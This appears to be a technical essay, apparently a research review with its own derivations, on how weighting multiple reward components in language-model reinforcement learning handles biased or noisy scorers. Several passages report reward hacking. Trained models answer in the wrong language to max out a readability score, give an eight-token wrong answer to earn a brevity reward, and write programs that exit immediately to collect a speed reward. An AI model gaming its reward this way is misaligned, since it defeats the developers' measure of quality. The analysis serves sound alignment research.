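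Raychev and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in that comparison. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold model answered directly, so it may have shared the direct judges' preferences. A different language model preferred the stories from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage. The study covers only creative writing, and no human rated the results.

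In one setting, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories a policy wrote when its gold rating peaked began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that nearly all the others open the same way, so the reward did not discourage the repetition. The gold model also compared stories in pairs, and its rating did not reveal the repetition either.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that training with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely varied improved true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate models. The model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were too similar to give a strong training signal. A less accurate model's advantage may not last, because true quality levels off sooner with it and may fall if training continues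 long enough.

The same paper separates accuracy on the policy's own responses from accuracy on responses in an existing dataset. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Testing on the policy's own responses comes closer to measuring the overvaluation term, but the result holds only for the policy at the time of the test. Each update changes the policy's responses, so a component that passed at the start of training may fail later even if it hasn't changed.

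## Which errors can a change of weights remove?

Developers can lower the weight of a component that starts to fail, but this doesn't make its scores more accurate. Any correction has to come from the other components, and how much they can correct depends on the pattern of the errors.

Let q(x, y) be the true quality of response y to prompt x. A set of weights removes all error if, for every prompt and response,

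Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y) = a · q(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

The prompt-wide offset b(x) is harmless, and the factor a has the same effect as a change in β. With a KL penalty, the condition is also necessary, because two rewards lead to the same optimal policy only if the difference between them, after dividing each by its own β, depends only on the prompt (own derivation). Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so any increasing function of q is enough.

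This condition is hard to meet. A prompt with 1,000 possible responses has 999 independent differences in quality, and three weights would have to reproduce all of them. This is possible only if the components' errors follow a simple pattern, for instance if they all come from a single feature such as length.

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one copy of a model on each reward and then average the copies' parameters. They prove that if a user's reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, with non-negative weights, then some average of the copies is optimal for that user. The proof assumes that averaging produces a complete set of Pareto-optimal models, which their experiments approximately support. In their image-captioning test, the user's reward was a mixture of the two training metrics, so the condition on the user's reward held by construction. The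 result therefore covers uncertainty about how a user would trade off the available rewards, but not cases where no mixture of them represents quality.

### Cancelling a length bias

Take two components that both reward length, where ℓ is the length of a response in standard deviations from the average:

r₁ = q + 0.6ℓ

r₂ = q + 0.2ℓ

If the weights add up to 1, the combined reward is q + (0.6w₁ + 0.2w₂)ℓ. If they are also non-negative, the coefficient of ℓ is a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.2, so the best one can do is lower it to 0.2 by dropping r₁ altogether.

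A third component with the opposite bias makes it possible to cancel the length term. If r₃ = q − 0.4ℓ, weights of 2/3 on r₂ and 1/3 on r₃ remove it exactly. Such a component is plausible, since some recent reward models penalise padding. The third component doesn't need to measure quality. Adding a plain length penalty, −ℓ, to r₂ with a weight of 0.2 would also leave only q.

Negative weights can cancel the bias without a third component. Weights of −0.5 on r₁ and 1.5 on r₂ give −0.3ℓ + 0.3ℓ = 0. But these weights amplify noise. If each component has independent noise with variance σ², the weighted sum has noise variance σ² · Σ wᵢ². The table compares several choices of weights (own calculation).

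| Weights on r₁, r₂, r₃ | Coefficient of length | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4 | 0.50σ² |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 1.00σ² |
| −0.5, 1.5, 0 | 0 | 2.50σ² |
| 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.56σ² |
| 4/19, 6/19, 9/19 | 0 | 0.37σ² |

The weighting in the last row has the least noise of any that removes the bias. Equal weights on all three components give only slightly less noise, 0.33σ², but leave a length coefficient of 0.13. Removing the bias therefore adds very little noise when an oppositely biased component is available.

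Negative weights amplify noise much more when the biases are similar. If the two coefficients were 0.6 and 0.5, the weights would have to be −5 and 6, and the noise variance would be 61σ². A negative weight also rewards the policy for lowering r₁. If r₁ is the only component that detects some other fault, such as an invented source, training will encourage that fault.

Whether reducing bias is worth the added noise depends on how one uses the score. If quality and length are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the weights −0.5 and 1.5 correlate better with quality than r₂ alone only if σ is below about 0.16 (own calculation). But correlation understates the harm of the bias in training, because the policy can learn to exploit the bias by lengthening all its answers, while it can't learn to exploit noise unrelated to any feature.

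All these cancellations require knowing the coefficients. If the coefficient in r₃ were really −0.1, the weights 2/3 and 1/3 would leave 0.1ℓ in the sum. The coefficients may also change as training changes the responses, because a reward model that gives higher scores for extra length at 200 words may not do so at 800. Fixed weights that cancelled the bias at the start would then stop cancelling it. Someone who kept measuring the coefficients could adjust the weights, but measuring them would require evidence about quality as well as the scores.

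### Noise and shared error

Weights can reduce noise, although no component can be relied on to offset another's noise, because noise has no consistent direction. Suppose that rᵢ = q + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent with variances vᵢ. If the weights add up to 1, the error in the weighted sum has variance Σ wᵢ² vᵢ. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one component to another barely changes the variance, so wᵢvᵢ must be the same for every component. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/vᵢ, and the remaining variance is 1 / Σ(1/vᵢ) (own derivation).

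Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and two components have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Equal weights give a noise variance of 1.25 and a correlation with quality of 1/√2.25 ≈ 0.67. The better component alone has a correlation of 0.71, so adding the noisier one at equal weight makes the reward worse. Weights proportional to the inverse noise variances, 1 and 1/4, are 0.8 and 0.2. They reduce the noise variance to 0.8 and raise the correlation to 0.75. In best-of-16 sampling with normal errors, switching from equal weights to these would raise the average quality of the chosen response from 1.18 to 1.32 (own calculation).

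These weights depend on the variance of each component's noise, not the variance of its scores. A component's scores may vary widely either because it is noisy or because it separates good answers from bad ones well.

Adding more components reduces the noise further, but only the part that is independent between components. Suppose each component is rᵢ = q + s + eᵢ, where s is a shared error with a variance of 0.5 that is unrelated to q. If the weights add up to 1, s remains unchanged in the weighted sum, so the sum's correlation with quality cannot exceed 1/√1.5 ≈ 0.82. If each component's own noise, eᵢ, has a variance of 1, equal weighting gives a correlation of 0.63 with one component, 0.79 with ten and 0.81 with a hundred (own calculation).

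Negative weights don't help here either. They removed the length bias because r₁ and r₂ had different amounts of it, but this error enters every component equally, so weights that cancel it also cancel quality. The scores depend on q and s only through their sum, so no statistic of the scores can distinguish q + s from quality alone.

Reward models trained on the same human choices are likely to share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

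### Attributes that no component measures

Reweighting also fails when no component measures some part of quality. If two responses get the same score from every component, they get the same total under any weights. The optimal policy then keeps the starting model's odds between them, even if one names the right drug and the other a wrong one, as in the medical example (own derivation).

The outcome can be worse if the missing attribute competes with the measured ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, all drawing on the same limited resources. An AI system receives a proxy reward that depends on only some of these attributes. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the system could still raise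 its reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The argument works for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, so it holds for any positive weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which people's overall utility falls without limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

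Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so utility is 16. If resources shift evenly, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. Other non-negative weights on revenue and engagement lead to a final utility between 10 and 14.1 (own calculation), so changing the weights can reduce the loss but cannot keep final utility at its starting level of 16.

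This model assumes complete optimisation under a tight budget. In a language model, the attributes missing from the reward need not compete with the measured ones, and a KL penalty or early stopping can halt optimisation before it reduces them much. In the example, stopping at the right moment would have raised utility by 4 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how changing the proxy over time can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). The sensitivities of revenue and engagement start at 0.5 and those of the other two attributes at about 0.07, so the designers' proxy works well at first. Once all four values reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and increasing this proxy further reduces utility.

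If a person repeatedly chooses the most sensitive attributes for the proxy, utility is guaranteed to improve until the largest sensitivities become equal. The guarantee assumes that the person sees the whole state, knows which attributes matter in it, and can replace the attributes in the proxy. It also assumes that the system wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than the person can react. Without the no-waste assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. A rule that only shifts weight between revenue and engagement meets none of the three conditions on the person, so this result does not support dynamic weighting of a fixed set of components.

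### What a schedule adds

The weighted-sum condition concerns one set of weights, whereas dynamic weighting uses many sets in succession. In a simple setting, anything the sequence can achieve can also be achieved by some single set.

Suppose that each task ends after a single response and that the components do not change. The policy is tabular, meaning that it has a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. Training uses natural policy gradient, which adjusts an ordinary gradient step for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for such a policy, each step simply multiplies the old probabilities by an exponential factor. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes the same step as maximising expected reward minus the KL divergence from the current policy,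 and *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) writes it with a step size η_t that can vary. With weights wᵢ(t) at step t, it becomes

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η_t Σᵢ wᵢ(t) rᵢ(x, y))

Multiplying all the steps together adds up their exponents:

π_T(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(H Σᵢ w̄ᵢ rᵢ(x, y))

where H = Σ_t η_t and w̄ᵢ = (1/H) Σ_t η_t wᵢ(t)

Here w̄ᵢ is the average weight of component i over the run. Holding the weights at w̄ from the start, with the same step sizes, gives exactly the same final policy (own derivation).

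In the two-component length example, putting all the weight on r₁ for half the run and on r₂ for the other half, in either order, leaves a length coefficient of 0.4, as do equal weights throughout. The result is the same whether someone planned the weights in advance or an algorithm chose them in response to the policy's progress. An average of non-negative weights is non-negative, so no schedule of non-negative weights can bring the length coefficient below 0.2.

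With a KL penalty towards the starting model, the final policy still matches that of a fixed weighting, but this weighting is now an average that favours recent weights. If the step size η is constant and each step includes the penalty, the influence of a step shrinks by a factor of 1 + ηβ with every later step. For example, if ηβ = 0.01, a step taken 100 steps before the end has about 37% as much influence as the last one (own derivation).

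A schedule can still be useful here, because nobody knows the best fixed weights in advance and finding them may take many training runs. An algorithm that adjusts the weights might reach a good average in a single run, although developers could have held the weights fixed at that average.

Real training differs from this setting. A language model's parameters affect all its responses, so training on one prompt changes the answers to others, and early updates influence what later ones can achieve. The order in which the weights are applied can therefore matter.

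Sampling also matters because an exact step adjusts every response, however rare, whereas a real step uses only the responses the policy produces. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 10%, and an early phase that emphasises brevity divides its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its probability falls to roughly 1 in 200,000. Even if later weights strongly favour the answer, a run that samples eight answers per prompt will hardly ever produce it again (own calculation). Averaging the weights from the start might have kept it common enough to learn from. A schedule can also help by making good answers more common before a harder component receives much weight.

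Another difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes during training and differs between prompts. One schedule can therefore produce different average weights for different prompts (own derivation). In multi-turn tasks, the value of an action depends on what the policy does later, so the scores inside the exponential change with the policy. A component's scores also change if developers retrain it during the run.

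These departures let a schedule change how fast training improves and where it ends, but they do not correct the length bias. As long as the weights on r₁ and r₂ are non-negative, the reward at each step has a length coefficient of at least 0.2 relative to quality. The policy therefore never trains on an unbiased reward, and if it ended without a length bias, something other than the reward would have prevented the bias.

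### Convex and non-convex fronts

The most common theoretical argument for dynamic weighting concerns the shape of the Pareto front. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights "provably" miss the non-convex parts of a front and that dynamic weights can help a policy approach them.

For example, three responses might score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two components. Each of the first two scores lower than the third on one component, so the third is Pareto optimal among the three. Yet no choice of non-negative weights gives it the highest total score. If the weights add up to 1, it scores 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. The front is non-convex, meaning here that the third response lies in a dent in it.

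The dent disappears if the policy can choose at random. Giving the first and second responses half the time each yields an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both components. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that whenever policies may be random, the set of achievable average rewards is convex, so each point on the front is optimal under some fixed non-negative weighting. They reject the older belief that these sets are irregular, which they attribute to works including the two that Lu, Wang and colleagues cite for their claim about fixed weights.

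Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, find that the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. They also confirm that fixed weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies if policies must be deterministic. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that random policies can reach combinations of rewards that deterministic ones cannot. The theorem for random policies is relevant here because language models normally sample their responses.

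Lu, Wang and colleagues base their case on the complicated, non-linear relation between a model's parameters and its rewards. That alone does not make the front non-convex, because a tabular policy's probabilities can also depend non-linearly on its parameters, and its front is convex. A real network cannot represent every possible policy, so its front might have dents, or non-convex parts. But choosing at random between two trained models for each prompt would fill any such dent in average rewards (own derivation). In the tabular setting, dynamic weights end at a policy that fixed weights also reach, so they would not reach a policy in a dent even if there were one.

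Fixed weights do make it hard to select a particular balance between objectives in practice. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action scores (0.2, 0.8) and another scores (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two scores 0.5, so the reward favors none of them. With any other weights, the best policy is a corner solution that always takes whichever action has the higher weighted score. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that almost all weightings lead to corners like these, and that a tiny change in weights can move the solution from one corner to another. In experiments, this instability could easily look like a non-convex front.

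Their remedy is to add to the reward a strongly concave term that favours spreading probability over several actions. The usual KL penalty has the same effect. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that takes both actions equally often, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on the first component give the first action probabilities of 50%, 77% and 92% (own calculation), so small changes in the weights change the policy gradually. Qiu and colleagues propose a different remedy, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value of each component. It can select individual points on a flat face, where a weighted sum gives every point the same score.

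Lu, Wang and colleagues did find gains from dynamic weighting when they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One of their methods adjusts the weights using the components' gradients. With GRPO, its Pareto-optimal checkpoints averaged an accuracy of 0.836, a length of 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.980. The three fixed weightings in that comparison had similar accuracy (0.830 to 0.836), but their responses were longer (831 to 861 tokens) and scored lower on clarity (0.948 to 0.960). Across three training algorithms, the method also reached its Pareto front in about six fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70.

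This does not show that the method reached a trade-off that fixed weights cannot. The dynamic weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while every fixed weighting tested gave conciseness at least 0.25. A proper test would train again with weights fixed at the dynamic method's averages, but the paper reports no such run. In another of its experiments, which used different training settings, GRPO with fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for conciseness and clarity averaged an accuracy of 0.837, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970, almost the same as the dynamic method. Averages over checkpoints can hide differences between Pareto fronts, but the result suggests that training settings matter about as much as the weights do.

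The paper also reports only limited gains for two models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate. The gains elsewhere fit better with a simpler explanation that the paper also gives, which is that models learn conciseness quickly and the weight is then more useful on accuracy. If dynamic weighting instead made otherwise unreachable trade-offs possible, one might expect it to help most when the components conflict.

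The response scoring (0.4, 0.4) could still be the best if quality means the lower of the two scores. Its quality is then 0.4, while that of the other two is 0. For example, if the components are correctness and politeness, users might prefer answers that are moderately good on both counts to a model that alternates between rude correct answers and polite wrong ones, even though the alternating model has a better average on both. Quality in this sense is not a weighted sum, and in the tabular setting no schedule of non-negative weights helps. If all three responses start out equally likely, any such schedule with some positive weight makes the balanced one *less* likely (own derivation).

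A product of the scores would choose the balanced response. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) compared multiplying and adding scores for simple features such as length, lack of repetition and relevance. Multiplying produced a win rate of 37.2% against a reference model's answers, compared with 36.2% for adding. It also produced shorter answers, at 165 tokens instead of 199. The difference in win rate is small, but it illustrates that how the scores are combined can matter as well as how they are weighted.

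### Biases that vary by prompt

A component's bias often varies from prompt to prompt, though we have treated it as constant so far. For example, extra length may improve a list of travel ideas but add nothing to an answer that gives the date of a battle.

Suppose r₁ is accurate on open-ended questions but adds 0.4ℓ on closed ones, where ℓ is response length, while r₂ is accurate on closed questions but subtracts 0.4ℓ on open-ended ones. If r₁ has weight w and r₂ has weight 1 − w, the length coefficient is 0.4w on closed questions and −0.4(1 − w) on open-ended ones. These coefficients always differ by 0.4, so no single w makes both zero. Setting w = 1 for open-ended questions and w = 0 for closed ones removes the bias (own derivation).

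With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.2 and −0.2. If closed and open-ended prompts are equally common, the bias averages zero over all prompts, but it does not cancel in training, which compares responses to the same prompt. Closed answers become too long and open-ended ones too short, while average length may look normal. Changing the weights over time does not solve this, because in the tabular setting such a schedule gives every prompt the same average weights.

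Kim and Seo provide some evidence that the type of question matters. They tested whether simple, visible features could replace a learned reward model, using Starling, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold standard. Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps but lowered it after that. They then multiplied length by the share of distinct three-word sequences, to discourage repetition, and by the response's relevance to the question.

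Their final version keeps the reward just described for open-ended questions. For closed questions, it drops the length term and replaces relevance to the question with similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 classified the questions, and its decisions matched the researchers' in about 83% of 100 cases.

Separating the types made the gold score follow the proxy more consistently. The rank correlation between the two across checkpoints rose from 0.86 to 0.99 on the Anthropic-HH dataset and from 0.86 to 0.97 on the AlpacaFarm dataset. The linear correlation on Anthropic-HH fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.92. For AlpacaFarm, the researchers also tested a version with randomly assigned types.

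| Model | Win rate | Relevant sentences | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| Same reward for all questions | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Reward depends on type | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |
| Types assigned at random | 34.8% | 82.6% | 28.4 |

The last column measures overlap with reference answers on tasks the model had not trained on, many of which call for a constrained answer. Using a single reward for all questions lowered this score by 12.3 points, while using separate rewards did not lower it. The single reward had the higher win rate, but GPT-4 was the judge, and Kim and Seo note that such judges tend to favour long answers. On Anthropic-HH, the two versions had almost equal win rates, 23.2% and 23.4%, but the one with separate rewards gave shorter answers, averaging 243 tokens instead of 305.

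The change involved more than reweighting, because the reward for closed questions also used a reference answer, which is new information about quality. The run with random types is a fairer comparison, since it also used reference answers but often on the wrong questions. It did worse on all three measures, so matching the reward to the question seems to have helped beyond the effect of adding reference answers. However, the results have no error margins, and the 2.4-point gap in win rate is small enough to be chance, though the 6.5-point gap on other tasks is more convincing.

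## What do weighting rules that see only the rewards do with a flawed component?

Kim and Seo could match the reward to the question because they knew which questions were open-ended. Most automatic weighting rules lack this information. They compute the weights from the components' own scores, using how widely the scores vary, how quickly they rise, or which changes to the model would raise them. The rules therefore take little computation and are easy to apply to any set of components. But none of these quantities directly shows whether a component measures what it should, so a flawed component gains or loses weight depending on how the flaw affects them.

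### Nominal weight and actual influence

The weight that a developer sets for a component can differ greatly from the component's influence on training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure that influence by the component's correlation with the advantage A, the group-normalised reward that GRPO trains on. For very large groups, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

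Corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Σ_{j≠i} Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / (σᵢ σ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the component and σ is that of the total reward. If the components are uncorrelated, this reduces to σᵢ/σ, or wᵢσᵢ/σ with weights. Two uncorrelated components with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage (own calculation). Training then follows the second and almost ignores the first.

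A component's influence also varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are correct, so a 0-or-1 correctness score has a standard deviation of 0.5. A length score with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25 then has a correlation of only about 0.10 with the advantage. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the correctness score doesn't vary, and the correlation with length is 1. Cutting the weight on length to 0.01 makes no difference in such a group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight (own calculation).

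*The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) derives this cancellation for a length penalty with an adaptive weight. The weight is meant to penalise length heavily on easy problems and little or not at all on difficult ones. But when every answer to a difficult problem is wrong, GRPO turns even a tiny penalty into the whole training signal. To fix this, the paper normalises the outcome reward and the penalty separately and applies the weight afterwards.

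A developer who suspects that a component has a length bias can cut its weight almost to zero, but under ordinary GRPO the bias will still determine the outcome in every group where the other components tie. Only a weight of exactly zero prevents this (own derivation).

### Giving every component the same spread

MO-GRPO normalises each component within the group before adding them up:

A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ)

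If the K components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its scale. The method is a form of dynamic weighting because it divides each component's weight by a standard deviation that changes from group to group.

MO-GRPO can reduce the influence of noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested it on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of 50 actions. Each action had a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution. One component's score was this value plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and another's was the value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A third added noise with a standard deviation of 1 and subtracted a tenth of the noisiest component's score. MO-GRPO found a good policy faster than both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

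While the policy still chooses all actions equally often, the plain sum of the three components has a correlation of 0.30 with the true value. Dividing each component by its standard deviation raises the correlation to 0.91 (own calculation). This works because noise gave the worst component's scores a wide spread, so the division reduces that component's weight. If a component had little noise and even less signal, the same rule would amplify its noise, because it gives every component the same spread.

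In a translation experiment, researchers trained small language models to translate from English into Japanese or Chinese, with one reward component for accuracy and another for readability. The readability component was biased rather than noisy, because it could give high scores to text in the wrong language. In one example, a model trained with GRPO to produce readable Japanese answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability.

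The table shows results for translation into Chinese with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the original. The "patched" score adds a large penalty for text in the wrong language.

| Training method | Readability score | Output not in Chinese | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.7% | 50.0% |
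| GRPO | Original | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | Original | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO | Patched | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | Patched | 0.6% | 74.0% |

This is good evidence that reweighting can sometimes contain a flawed component. The judge was not part of the reward, and MO-GRPO improved results nearly as much as patching the score did. But the method could not detect that readability was the faulty component. In the Japanese runs where the researchers tracked the spread, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, so equalising their spread reduced readability's influence. If the accuracy scores had varied more, the same rule would have increased the faulty component's influence (own derivation).

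The benefit may not require weights that change during training, either. The researchers also estimated each component's mean and standard deviation once, on an older translation dataset, and kept them fixed. The model trained this way didn't exploit the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, but warn that fixed estimates can become unsuitable when the type of text changes.

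Giving components equal influence can also stall training. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a score for staying close to a reference length. Under GRPO, the reward model's score for the Qwen model rose from 5.55 to 5.81, while the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Under MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, and the Llama model also hardly changed. Ichihara and colleagues think a model should stay near its starting point when two important components conflict. But the lack of change could equally mean that cancelling the length bias also cancelled real gains in quality, and the test had no outside measure to check for this.

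They acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability. They suggest weights that reflect confidence in each component, but leave choosing them to future work.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrive at nearly the same rule from a different starting point. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no components, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second response passes one component or both. GDPO normalises each component separately, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response passes both, so passing both produces a stronger update than passing one. It then normalises the summed advantages across the batch, which keeps update sizes stable when developers add more components.

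Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, where a model must call outside programs in a set format, and averaged the results over five training runs. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in formatting. Removing only the division by the standard deviation from GRPO kept the smaller model from ever learning the format.

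These components were sound or nearly sound, because a format checker can verify the format and the correctness score compares each tool call with a known answer. The experiments therefore support GDPO for combining good components, but they don't show what happens when a flawed component gets an equal share.

### When one component is easier to satisfy

Equalising the spread of reward components does not ensure that training improves them equally, even when the components are sound. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics with a correctness score and a score for staying within 4,000 tokens. Shortening an answer is easier than solving a problem, and under both GRPO and GDPO the models reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness recovered better under GDPO. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter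 model scored 29.8% before this training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of answers over the limit. That share clearly rose in most comparisons only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Awarding the length score only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The change also made the effect of the weights more predictable.

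Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain the pull towards the easier component with a small model. A policy can choose an "easy" action that always earns the auxiliary reward, such as brevity, or a "hard" action that aims for the primary reward, such as correctness. A single response earns both rewards with probability η under either action. Otherwise, the easy action earns only the auxiliary reward, and the hard action earns the primary reward with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. With equal weights, the easy action's expected reward is higher by

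(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

per unit of weight. They prove that in this setting, GRPO's average update leads to the easy action from any starting point, as long as η and ρ are below 1. The result covers every rule that treats the components symmetrically and rewards success on one of them, and they report that MO-GRPO fails in the same way.

In one of the paper's simulations, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so the hard action succeeds most of the time. True quality, which weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, has an expected value of 0.83 for the hard action and 0.19 for the easy one (own calculation). Yet the symmetric reward is slightly higher for the easy action, at 1.10 points against 1.01, and the policy ends up choosing it despite being initially more likely to choose the hard one.

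Both components in this model are sound, so the right weights solve the problem. Under exact policy gradient, the hard action wins whenever the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary weight (own derivation). If the primary weight is 1, the auxiliary weight must be below 0.9 on a prompt that the model usually solves and below 0.05 on one that it solves 5% of the time. A weight that is safe for easy prompts can therefore fail on difficult ones. This fits the finding from real training that a lower auxiliary weight delays the collapse without preventing it, and that a weight that is safe for one model size fails for another.

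The real runs also show how a component can become easy to exploit. One brevity reward gave the full reward to any response under 200 tokens. A model trained on the plain sum was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, and it replied with only a wrong guess, eight tokens long. Other models learned to write programs that exited immediately, which earned a reward for speed. Neither component checked whether the output was correct, though a short answer or a fast program is useful only if it is.

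Li and colleagues propose giving one component priority. Their method first trains briefly on each component alone and picks the one that changes the policy least, on the assumption that exploitable components cause large shifts. A response then earns credit for the other component only if it satisfies the chosen one. With Qwen3-4B and a brevity reward, at least one of four attempts was correct on 58.1% of problems, compared with 22.0% for the plain sum. The method picked correctness in every setting they tested.

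However, a small shift in the policy does not prove that a component is reliable. A component that scores responses at random gives the policy nothing consistent to learn, so it might cause less change than a sound component and receive priority (own derivation). The reported runs used components with a clear meaning, so they do not test this case.

### Weights that follow training progress

Lu and colleagues propose two rules that adjust the reward weights in response to progress during training.

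One uses the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of results covers. With two components it is an area. A result of (0.8, 0.5) covers the rectangle from (0, 0) to that point, an area of 0.40. After each training step, the method evaluates the model on separate validation problems and calculates ΔHV, the hypervolume that the new result adds to those already found. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

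0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 when a step adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. Zero rewards led to longer and worse responses, probably because another term in the training objective then dominated the updates, so the multiplier has a floor of 0.5.

This rule never changes the ratios between the weights. It only strengthens updates that follow apparent progress, as measured by the components themselves. Suppose the result above consists of accuracy and brevity, and the brevity score is easy to exploit. The rule can then boost exploiting brevity more than improving accuracy. A new result of (0.78, 0.7) loses accuracy but adds an area of 0.156, which gives a multiplier of 0.73. A result of (0.85, 0.5) improves accuracy but adds only 0.025, which gives a multiplier of 0.54 (own calculation).

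In standard GRPO the multiplier should have no effect, because the normalisation removes any factor shared by the whole group (own derivation). Yet answers averaged 619 tokens with the multiplier and 701 without it when the weights favoured accuracy, and 731 with it and 650 without it when they favoured efficiency. If the experiments used GRPO's usual normalisation, chance alone can produce differences of about 80 tokens. The gradient-based method's lead in length, given earlier, was more than twice as large, though two pairs of runs are not much evidence to judge by.

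Across three training algorithms and three sets of weights, the hypervolume method was better on all three components in four of nine comparisons, by my count. It needed 2.5 fewer steps on average with GRPO, but about 1.5 more with the other two algorithms.

The other rule changes the weights themselves. Let Jᵢ be the policy's average reward on component i. Its gradient, ∇Jᵢ, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that average fastest. The method calculates an influence for each component and updates the weights:

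Iᵢ = ⟨∇Jᵢ, Σₖ ∇Jₖ⟩

wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(ηIᵢ / μ)

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way. η is the learning rate, and μ controls how far the weights can move in one step. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Because the sum includes component i itself, Iᵢ combines the squared length of its own gradient with its inner products with the other gradients. A component gains weight if the model still has much to learn from it or if learning it also helps with the others.

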